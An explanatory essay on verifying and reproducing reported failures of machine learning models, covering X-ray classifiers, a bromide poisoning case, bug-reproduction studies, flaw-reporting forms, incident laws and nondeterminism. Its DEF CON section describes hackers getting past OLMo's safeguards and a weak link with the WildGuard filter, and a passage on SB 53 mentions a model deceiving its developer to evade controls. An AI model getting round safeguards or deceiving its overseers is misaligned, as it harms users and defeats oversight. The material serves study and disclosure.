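# How reproducible and verifiable are reported failures of machine learning models?

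## What would it take to confirm a reported model failure?

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. It may sort X-rays, filter spam, answer questions or operate other software as an agent. When a radiologist reports a finding the model missed, or a user posts a screenshot of alarming advice, somebody has to work out whether the report is true, how far the problem extends and what caused it. Software engineers have done this with ordinary programs for decades and have good tools for it, but those tools only partly carry over to models because of how models produce their outputs.

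### How a model produces an output

In a conventional program, developers write the logic themselves. To build a model, as Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues explain in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023), they set up a mathematical structure such as a neural network and train it on a dataset, and the learned function then handles inputs that were not in the data. The training program repeatedly feeds in examples, measures how far the outputs fall from the desired answers, and slightly adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a collapsed lung, and usually no single weight corresponds to one. A learning algorithm can therefore be free of bugs while the resulting model still departs from what its makers wanted, as Seca points out in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine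 Learning* (2021), because the data define what counts as correct and can misrepresent the problem.

A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to categories. Given a chest X-ray, it typically computes a score between 0 and 1 for each condition, and a person chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a positive finding. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on X-rays from three US hospital systems. They set the threshold so that the model would catch 95 percent of the pneumonia cases in each test set, as a screening programme might, accepting that it would miss the other 5 percent.

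Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The surrounding program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. Suppose that, after a question about table salt, the token that begins a safe answer has a probability of 0.97 and the token that begins a dangerous one has 0.03. About three users in a hundred will get the dangerous beginning, and because every later token depends on the earlier ones, their answers may be almost entirely different from everyone else's. An operator can eliminate the random draw by having the program always take the most likely token, though small differences in the computer's arithmetic can still occasionally change an answer.

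### A crash and a misread X-ray

An ordinary bug might be a photo editor that crashes whenever a user opens a certain file. The user sends the file and the version number. An investigator opens the file in that version, and the editor crashes again with an error message that includes a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at that moment. The investigator follows the trace to a line of code that reads past the end of the image data, corrects the line, and opens the file again without a crash. The developers then add the file to the tests they run before each release, so that they will notice if the bug returns.

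Reports of this sort have a standard format. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes 53 reports of bugs that AI tools had found by fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual inputs to see if any make it fail. Each report gave the version, the component, the smallest input that triggered the bug, the commands to run and the stack trace. Maintainers reached a definite verdict on 39 of the reports and accepted 37 of those.

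Suppose a hospital reports that a classifier scored an X-ray of a collapsed lung as clear. There is no error message, because the program ran to the end and returned a number. The investigator can run the film again and will probably get the same number, but there is no faulty line of code to find, since the score came from arithmetic on a great many weights at once. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), which proposes handling reports about models much as the security industry handles reports about software, lists the possible repairs as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Retraining also changes the scores of other films. If the retrained model gets the reported film right, that is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed, because the film may have been added to the training data. To test the repair, the investigator needs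 a fresh set of films with collapsed lungs and a fresh set without.

Dangerous advice from a chatbot can be even harder to confirm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 case report in the AI Incident Database, describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after reading in ChatGPT, by his account, that bromide can stand in for chloride. His doctors had no log of the conversation and accepted that they would never know for certain what he had read. From the dates, they inferred that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning, though it said that context matters. This result makes the man's account more believable, but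 it does not show what he asked or what answer he got.

### Four claims inside one report

A report of a model failure can contain four claims: that the output occurred, that it recurs, that it comes from the model itself, and that a particular cause explains it. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people tend to treat them as one. The X-ray example shows how one claim can be established while the next remains unresolved.

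Suppose the hospital's system stored the film, the model's version and a score of 0.12. An investigator could then confirm that the failure happened, which the doctors in the bromide case could not do, but might still be unable to check whether it would happen again. The vendor may have since replaced the model, and getting 0.81 for the same film from the new version would reveal little about the old one. This is common with models that companies run on their own servers. Users often cannot see which version they are using, as Cattell and colleagues note, and once the company has fixed a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it.

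Suppose instead that the old version is still available and returns 0.12 every time. Even so, the fault may lie outside the model. The hospital's software might crop the edge off each film before passing it on, which would produce the same score on every test. The people using the system may also have made the error. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 adverse-event reports that the US Food and Drug Administration held on AI medical devices. One described a patient whose heart analysis came back negative in January 2019. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a scan then showed that the result had been wrong. The manufacturer investigated and attributed the false negative to a human analyst's mistake, not to the software. That is the manufacturer's own finding, and Babic and colleagues would like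 an independent party to investigate such cases.

Faults outside the model are fairly common. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 recalls among 903 devices. Of the recalled devices, 12 had problems with how people used them, 11 had software problems and 10 had problems with their output. In open-source projects built on machine learning, Morovati and colleagues classed nearly half of the genuine issues they sampled as bugs affecting the machine learning components, and the rest were elsewhere.

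Sometimes the supposed right answer changes. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, an AI tool missed or under-rated lesions in 29 of 990 lung scans. When the researchers reclassified those 29 cases under newer criteria, they counted all of them as negative.

Even if the film is sound, the lung really is collapsed and the model is at fault, we still need to explain why the model gave 0.12. One well-documented possible cause is that it relies on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which are therefore common in the positive training images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5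 is guessing.) If the hospital's film shows no drain, this could explain the low score. But the AUROC gap is between two groups of films, which may differ in other ways too, so it cannot establish what caused the score on this one.

Zech and colleagues got closer to a cause by changing the training data. They had found that a network could identify which of two hospital systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, and that pneumonia was far more common in one of them. So they built some training sets in which the two systems had equal pneumonia rates and others in which the rates differed roughly tenfold. Models trained on the unequal sets did better on new X-rays from the same two systems, but not on X-rays from a third. This is good evidence that the models were using the difference between hospitals, but the researchers said they could not fully assess what else contributed.

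### Failure, flaw and incident

The missed collapsed lung is a failure, meaning a single output that breaks a stated expectation about what the model should do. A flaw is a systematic tendency to fail under describable conditions, such as a tendency to miss collapsed lungs when the picture shows no drain. An incident occurs if a doctor relies on the score and sends the patient home, and the patient comes to harm.

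The literature uses "incident" in different ways. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, and they use "incident" for an isolated mistake, harmful or not. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common reporting form for AI systems, reserves "incident" for a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The later meaning is more useful here because it separates the harm from the behaviour. An incident may involve no model failure, as the heart analysis shows, and a serious flaw may be present in a product for years before it harms anyone.

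The distinction between a failure and a flaw matters because everyone expects models to be wrong sometimes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it let one bad email through is of little use, and even thousands of such emails may call for only routine retraining. But a report that describes an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter is worth having. They make an exception for outputs so unacceptable that a single occurrence is enough.

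Babic and colleagues imagine a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 percent when the patient does not have it. Nobody can tell from this one case whether the device malfunctioned, because an 80 percent chance of disease is also a 20 percent chance of its absence. But if the device gives the same estimate for a hundred patients, about eighty should be ill. If only thirty are, the device is miscalibrated, which no individual report would have revealed.

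### When nobody wrote down what the model should do

Confirming a failure requires an expectation that the output violated. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a bug as an imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions, so vague requirements make it unclear what counts as a bug. Testers call whatever supplies the right answer a test oracle. For a photo editor the oracle is trivial, because the program should not crash. For X-rays, a radiologist's reading or a later scan is a reasonable oracle, but what counts as a failure still depends on the product's purpose. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, the algorithm missed 38 opacities but still flagged the examination as abnormal in 25 of those cases. It failed 38 times if its job is to name the finding, but closer to 13 times if its job is to move worrying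 films up the queue.

What counts as the intended use of a general-purpose chatbot is open to dispute. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the company's services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions. On that reading, the man was using ChatGPT for something it was not meant to do. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish each system's intent and scope in advance, with numbers where possible, and send disputes to an independent panel. They would also widen the scope to include uses that become common, even if the developer did not originally intend them. That seems right to the extent that the developer would otherwise decide which complaints count.

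Developers have since published long behavioural specifications, but these help less with judging individual outputs than one might hope. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three AI models judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification, and the verdicts varied substantially. In one case, a judge passed a response because it offered only educational examples, while another failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. The researchers attributed most disagreements to different readings of the principles, and fewer to oversight or error. Average scores vary less between judges. In *SpecEval* (2025), which scored models against the specifications of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the judges' averages differed only modestly, though one judge was consistently lenient and another strict. A specification may therefore be enough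 to compare two models fairly but not to settle a particular complaint. Longpre and colleagues concede that defining a reportable flaw involves normative choices about acceptable behaviour, and that others may dispute theirs.

### How different is this from an ordinary bug?

Some of the difficulties in confirming a model failure also arise with ordinary software. Many software bugs are intermittent. For example, two parts of a program may race to update the same record and cause a crash only when they arrive in the wrong order, perhaps once in ten thousand runs. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, one of the two reports that maintainers turned down concerned failures that appeared only with sanitizers, which are tools that add extra checks while a program runs. Ordinary software can also lack an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022)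 traces the idea of such "non-testable" programs to a 1982 paper by Weyuker. One workaround is to run several programs built to the same specification and look for disagreements, but this fails when they all share the same mistake. Some model behavior is easier to reproduce than many race conditions, such as a fixed classifier returning 0.12 for the same film every time.

So the difference is one of degree, and much of it is due to tools. A programmer investigating an intermittent crash can log the order of events, slow down one part of the program to trigger the crash, and eventually find the lines that allowed it. An investigator with a complete copy of the X-ray classifier can inspect every weight and intermediate number but will still struggle to say which of them amount to a mistake. The doctors in the bromide case had no such access and could only type a question and read the answer.

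## How often can reported failures be reproduced, and what information helps?

Developers of ordinary software fail to reproduce many of the bugs reported to them. In *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014) examined 188,319 reports from six projects, including the Firefox browser, the Eclipse programming tool and the apps of one private company. Developers had marked 32,124 of the reports (17 percent) as non-reproducible at least once. The rate ranged from 4 percent at the private company to 28 percent for Firefox. Developers did not necessarily reproduce the other 83 percent, since they also close reports for other reasons, such as deciding that a bug is not worth fixing.

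The researchers read 1,643 of the non-reproducible reports to find the causes. In 45 percent of them, another change to the program had apparently fixed the bug. In 24 percent the reporter's computer or settings differed from the developer's, and in 14 percent the report had too little detail. Another 12 percent came from people who expected the program to do something it was never meant to do. Only 3 percent involved failures that came and went unpredictably. That share is probably much larger for language models, which usually draw their words at random.

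Some reports labeled "non-reproducible" describe real bugs. Developers later marked about 3 percent of these reports as fixed, and about two thirds of the 120 that the researchers examined were real bugs that somebody had reproduced and repaired. Rejecting a report can also be harmful. Facebook's engineers once rejected one for lack of technical detail, though it described a vulnerability that let anyone post on other people's walls.

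### Where the 3 percent figure comes from

Several studies have examined the same question for deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. They cover bugs in the code that builds, trains or runs a model, not wrong answers from a finished model. In a typical case, a programmer tried to train a small network to compute "exclusive or" (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). The program ran without errors, but the network never improved because the programmer had chosen the wrong mathematical function for its last layer.

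*Imitation Game* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) states that developers can reliably reproduce only about 3 percent of deep learning bugs by hand. This commonly quoted figure appears to come from *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022), which ended up with 62 reproducible bugs out of 1,777 from GitHub, a code-hosting site, and 38 out of 1,296 from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

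But Morovati and colleagues were assembling a benchmark for testing debugging tools, not measuring how often bugs can be reproduced, and they kept looking until they had 100 bugs. They discarded bugs that needed a Python version older than 3.6, bugs in frameworks other than the two they had chosen, bugs unrelated to machine learning, and bug fixes described in languages other than English. None of the 169 bugs in one earlier dataset passed this screening. Some of the discarded bugs were irreproducible, usually because the report left out the data or did not say which software libraries the program needed. The 3 percent figure therefore counts bugs that nobody tried to reproduce as failures, along with bugs that nobody could reproduce, which makes it much too low as an estimate of how often a competent person would succeed.

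Ideally, a fix can be checked with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Morovati and colleagues found that the developers' own tests did this for 10 of 75 buggy applications from GitHub, or 13 percent. (Elsewhere the paper gives the total as 62, which would make it 16 percent.) For the other GitHub bugs, the researchers had to trust the developer's note that the bug was fixed. None of the Stack Overflow posts came with tests, so there they had to trust that an answer worked because the person asking had accepted it. They then wrote their own tests for the benchmark. Since training the same network twice can give different accuracies, many of these tests run the old and new versions about ten times each, average the results, and accept a range of values.

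### What made deep learning bugs reproducible

A later study, *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2024), had a very different success rate, reproducing 148 of 165 bugs, or 90 percent. One researcher worked on each bug for up to an hour, and a second person tried if the first failed. This took about 280 hours of work.

This figure is too high for much the same reason that the other is too low. The researchers drew most of their sample from Stack Overflow posts that included code and had an accepted answer, which suggests that somebody had already understood the problem. The rest came from a benchmark that Morovati and colleagues had built from reproducible bugs. Even so, some kinds of bugs were hard to reproduce. The researchers reproduced only three of the seven bugs involving graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks run.

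The study is more valuable for its account of what the researchers had to do to reproduce the failures. Most of the reproduced reports included some code, but only about 9 percent of the snippets ran as posted. The researchers had to add to or change the rest, and they list ten such edits. They filled in missing import lines, which tell a program which libraries to load, and replaced commands that newer versions of a library no longer accept. They also downloaded public datasets, rebuilt networks from written descriptions, and chose values for settings the reporter had not mentioned, such as the number of passes through the training data.

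The researchers often made up data to reproduce a failure. One user complained that a network was not learning and mentioned that each input was a sequence of 80 numbers and each target was a number between 1 and 3. The researchers trained the network on random numbers of that shape and saw the same lack of progress. A single missing line of code can prevent a failure from being reproduced. Another user said that a standard check in the Keras library was giving the wrong answer, but did not show how the program imported the library. Someone who tried the check with their own import lines got the right answer, and the question never received a precise response.

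This is looser than running the same system again under the reported conditions. When a program crashes with a particular error message and the rebuilt version crashes with the same message, the bug is very likely the same. But a network can fail to learn for many reasons, and random data might well be one of them. Shah and colleagues therefore ran such cases several times with different random data, settings and network sizes, to check that the symptom came from the reported code and not from what they had added. In one case, the reporter had an accuracy of 13.9 percent and had left two settings out of the report. The researchers tried common values for both and saw the problem in all five runs.

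Of the reports they successfully reproduced, about 88 percent had logs or error messages, 82 percent had code, 77 percent described the data, 58 percent described the network and 48 percent gave the training settings. It is hard to tell from these percentages which information helps, because nearly every report in the sample was reproduced and only 17 were not.

An experiment with 22 developers gives better evidence. Each developer tried to reproduce two bugs, and the researchers gave half of the developers a hint about where to look or how to begin, such as the name of the dataset. Developers with hints reproduced 96 percent of their bugs, compared with 73 percent for those without, and were about a quarter faster. Years of experience made no clear difference, although with so few people only a large effect would have shown up. The researchers had already reproduced all of these bugs and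 knew which information mattered, so their hints were better than what most reporters could supply. Still, the result gives some support for asking reporters for specific information.

### Handing the job to an agent

*Imitation Game* tests whether software can reproduce bugs from reports. Its program, RepGen, uses a language model to restate a bug report as what happened, what should have happened, and the steps to reproduce it. RepGen then searches the project's code for the relevant parts, makes a plan, and writes a script meant to trigger the bug. It checks the script for errors and for relevance to the report, and revises it if necessary. The researchers ran each finished script five times. To count as a success, it had to produce the same type of error as in the report or, for bugs that produce no error message, an average result within 5 percent of the reported one.

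RepGen reproduced 85 of 106 bugs (80 percent), taking four or five minutes for each. The best language model the researchers tested without RepGen reproduced 60 percent. These bugs were also a selected group, because Shah and colleagues kept only those they could reproduce by hand within an hour. The difference between the 80 percent and the 3 percent therefore doesn't show how much RepGen improves the success rate.

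Of the 21 reported failures that RepGen could not reproduce, ten involved libraries that had changed, often after the language model's training data ended. Six depended on particular data, such as an image listed in a dataset but missing from the disk, and five needed a particular hardware or software setup, such as a cluster of two machines. With GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, RepGen reproduced 8 of the 21, mostly those with changed libraries. Current models would probably reproduce more, but no model can identify a file missing from someone else's disk if the report omits that detail.

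Removing the step that rewrites the report cut the program's success rate from 80 to 23 percent. Part of this drop may be due to the program's fragility rather than the importance of well-organised reports, since removing any one of its six main components brought the rate below 50 percent.

The researchers also gave bugs to 27 developers, about half of whom received RepGen's script along with the report. Those with the script reproduced 96 percent of their bugs and took 11 minutes on average, while the others reproduced 73 percent and took 26 minutes. In both experiments, developers who had only the report failed to reproduce roughly a quarter of bugs that were known to be reproducible. This failure rate may be the most useful number in this literature, because it comes from people doing the task under fairly realistic conditions and does not depend on how the researchers counted the bugs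 they discarded.

These studies measured how often bugs in code can be reproduced. None measured how often anyone can reproduce a reported failure of a deployed language model, and there is no good way to derive one rate from the other. A programmer who reports a bug in training code can usually post the code, but someone who reports a chatbot's answer cannot post the chatbot, and an investigator cannot rebuild it from a description and some random data.

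### What the hackers at DEF CON had to show

A public exercise in 2024 more closely resembled failure reporting for a deployed model. At the DEF CON hacking conference that August, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports over two days. A panel judged the reports and awarded $7,400 in prizes (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*).

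The organisers had written a document about the model, called a model card, with deliberately overambitious claims about what the system could do and what it would refuse. A hacker had to show that one of these claims was false. The panel asked whether the reported problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. The evidence consisted of prompts, the model's replies, and a written argument that they showed a systematic failure. The exercise was testing a disclosure framework by Cattell and colleagues, who had argued that a reported problem with a model, unlike a security hole in ordinary software, must meet some threshold of statistical validity.

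The panel did not have to worry about whether the outputs had occurred, because the event's software recorded every prompt and reply. Participants therefore could not run a prompt fifty times and submit only the three failures. Spot checks found several reports in which the argument did not match the data. Investigators of real complaints often lack such records, and the doctors in the bromide case had none.

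The panel checked the simplest things first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. It sent most submissions back at the first stage, most often because the hacker had produced one example of a kind of failure that was already well known. Participants could revise and resubmit their reports, and many did so after talking to the panel.

McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports the panel accepted in the end, and the prize money gives only a rough idea. The panel paid $50 for an interesting single prompt, $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure, and a $1,000 bonus to one participant. If it made no other kinds of payment, the total paid is consistent with anywhere from about 20 to about 110 paid reports. Neither number would give a reproduction rate, because the panel rejected most reports as unimportant, not as untrue.

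### What they argued about

Much of the friction was over how many examples a hacker needed. One participant, a security engineer, began by submitting single prompts that got past the model's safeguards. In computer security, one working attack is normally enough because it proves that a vulnerability exists, but the panel wanted to know whether the attack worked in general or he had found a lucky prompt. He was frustrated, and the panel introduced the $50 prize partly for people like him. Participants then submitted many single-prompt attacks, which are easy to mass-produce, so the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. This frustrated him again, but he went on to produce systematic demonstrations and left with $2,350. The panel seems right to want more than one example when everyone expects a model to fail sometimes, though changing the rules halfway through probably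 added to the friction.

Other disagreements were about what counts as harm. The same answer may be fine for a chemistry student and dangerous for someone else, and the panel could see only the prompt. Some content is illegal or taboo in one country and acceptable in another. The panel brought in legal experts for some reports and looked up whether chemical formulas were dangerous. The panel could manage partly because most of the hackers had the same goal of getting past the safeguards. A company whose customers ask about medicine, law and tax would need a much wider range of experts to judge its reports.

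The organisers had paired OLMo with WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful requests and replies. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the two were connected in a more permissive way than it had expected. When WildGuard flagged a problem, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer, and OLMo did not always refuse. The participants did not know this, and many of their reports were partly about the connection between the two models. A participant who attributed a failure to OLMo or WildGuard alone could therefore have been wrong, even with a complete record of the conversation.

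A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. According to its card, the model supported all common uses, which could be taken to include legal advice. The panel agreed and changed the card to exclude that use. The warning is sensible, but the model's behavior stayed the same, and invented case law would no longer count as a violation in later reports.

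The people making these decisions came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which helped run OLMo's safety programme. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions, but the event had no independent panel for disputes like the one Cattell and colleagues had proposed. This seems to have worked well enough at a friendly event with an open model, but a company with more to lose might be less willing to accept that a report contradicts its documentation.

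### What belongs in a report

In 2025 a group of 34 researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its contents: the system involved, timestamps, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags for setting priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend measuring how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

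The system's identity and the steps to reproduce are the essential fields, since without them an investigator does not know what to run. The timestamp matters too, because the date may be the only clue to which version of a hosted model the user had, as it was in the bromide case. The frequency helps the investigator interpret a failed first attempt to reproduce the problem. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in fifty, a single safe answer is almost no evidence against the report.

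The policy field records why the output counts as a failure, which was often the real point of dispute at DEF CON, but it does not help anyone reproduce the output. The tags mainly help the recipient decide what to look at first.

Identifying the system in a report also takes more detail than it might seem. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compare 12 existing reporting systems and use Anthropic's Claude as an example. A person may be using one of several Claude models and versions, with or without extended thinking, through the company's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need the model, the version, the means of access and the user's location (because of local laws). Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or provide a free-text box. The user may not know the other details, especially if another company's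 product does not identify the model it runs on.

People who receive reports want more detail than those filling in the forms may have the patience to give. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a platform that pays people for reporting bugs, has 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. FLARE-AI tries to compromise by requiring six fields and offering up to 30 in all, depending on the type of problem. Nobody has yet published a test of whether reports made with FLARE-AI's form are easier to reproduce, like the experiments with deep learning bugs. Such a test would not be very hard to run, and we would learn more from it about which fields are best than from further argument.

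Estimating how often a model fails requires sending it many prompts, which is easiest to do with a program. But Longpre and Appel point out that a company's terms of service may forbid automatic data collection. They want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow reasonable rules. Otherwise, an outsider may have to settle for weak evidence or risk losing their account.

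### Which developers take such reports

Before these proposals, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who found flaws tended to email the developer, often without hearing back, or post them on social media. By mid-2026 the big developers had formal reporting channels, though with narrower scopes than the researchers wanted. Longpre and colleagues list a programme at Anthropic on the HackerOne platform, one at Google and two at OpenAI. Three of these four accept only vulnerabilities, roughly weaknesses that could lead to an incident. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, covers safety incidents. Google's programme sends complaints about the content of answers elsewhere and excludes one of the four types of prompt attack it defines.

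This makes it hard to know where to report a chatbot's bad medical advice. Many of the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted had not heard of the OpenAI and Anthropic channels. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each company. The 2025 proposal included a central office that would pass reports on to everyone affected.

FLARE-AI is a step in that direction. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release that July, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, though users could download a finished report and send it themselves. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other developers advised on its design, but advising on a form is a much smaller commitment than accepting it, and the developers'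 own forms remained the main way to send them reports.

### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

Some laws require companies to report serious incidents before anyone knows the cause. Longpre and colleagues mention Article 73 of the EU AI Act as an early example. It covers providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. A provider must report a serious incident once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. This last requirement helps with hosted models,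 where a quick repair can destroy the only copy of the version that failed.

The American state laws target developers of the most powerful models and have higher thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include an injury caused by loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million only 72 hours to report. If a man poisoned himself after reading a model's bad advice about salt,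 the incident would probably not meet California's definition, even if his doctors had the whole conversation.

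## Why can the same input give different answers, and how many runs are enough?

Even if the doctors in the bromide case had the whole conversation and the exact version of ChatGPT that produced it, they could send the same messages again and get a different answer. Variation in the output when the input and settings are unchanged is called nondeterminism. It has several causes, and an investigator can switch off some of them but usually also has to measure how often the failure occurs.

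### Random draws and temperature

Most of the variation is there on purpose, because the program running the model draws each token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token *i* a raw score of *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

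In the earlier table salt example, the dangerous answer had a 3 percent chance. If that was at temperature 1, and we consider only the safe and dangerous tokens, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the dangerous token's share to about 0.1 percent, and raising it to 2 increases the share to about 15 percent. At temperature zero, the program skips the draw and always takes the top token.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the most obvious source of noise, but it can also remove the failure someone is trying to reproduce. In the salt example, the model would choose the safe token every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. In his hypothetical set of true/false questions, a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to certainty. Its average score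 is 67 percent with ordinary sampling but 75 percent at temperature zero, where it always correctly answers the questions on which it had better than even odds.

Lowering the temperature can also make a model fail more often. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a coding agent based on DeepSWE-preview on 500 software issues. It resolved 31.4 percent of them at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature zero. An investigator should therefore use the same temperature as the user, if it is known.

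### Rounding

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers, partly because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The exact sum of 0.1 and 10<sup>20</sup> has 22 digits, but the usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 disappears. As a result, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives a less extreme example. A program added the same eight numbers in many different orders and got 102 different results, all close to the true total of zero.

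Language models often use a number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 depends on the order in which the numbers are added. The two orders it compares give the same result in FP32, which keeps about seven digits but takes twice as much memory.

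These errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs on the same question that produced identical text up to a certain point. In one run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75 percent against 43.91 percent for "have". In the other, it was "have", with 46.65 percent against 46.64 percent for "know".

### Other people's requests

Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers. Changing the order can change the rounding errors, and therefore the answer. If the order were always the same, the rounding errors and the answer would be the same every time.

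*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a chip with two processors. If the row is alone in its batch, one processor computes *a* + *b* while the other computes *c* + *d*, and the chip then adds the two results. If the batch has four rows, it is more efficient to give each processor whole rows, so a single processor adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. Both methods are correct, but rounding can make their results differ.

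According to Thinking Machines, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would repeat its answers exactly. A user controls only one of those requests, and the rest depend on how busy the service is. Other people's requests can change the last digits of the arithmetic behind a user's answer, although no information passes between conversations. Thinking Machines quotes and disagrees with Yuan and colleagues' version of a previously common explanation, that answers vary because a graphics processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one of these chips gives exactly the same result each time.

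### One different token

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Llama model's answers to 350 requests run one at a time with its answers to the same requests run in batches on a moderately busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed. For most requests, almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This probably exaggerates how much the meaning changed, because the comparison matches tokens by position, and one extra word early in a sentence would shift every token after it.

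The consequences are easier to see with agents. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. The agent then planned to "search for" a piece of code in the first run and to "check" the source in the second. In the first run, it assumed which file it needed, looked only there, and eventually inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and succeeded. A report that the agent failed in the first run would therefore be accurate even if someone reran the task and saw it succeed.

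### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines measured the variation by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but the same kind of split could separate a safe answer from a dangerous one.

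The company then replaced the routines that add up numbers with versions that use the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the variation. The new routines made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the new routines, and 42 seconds after some improvement.

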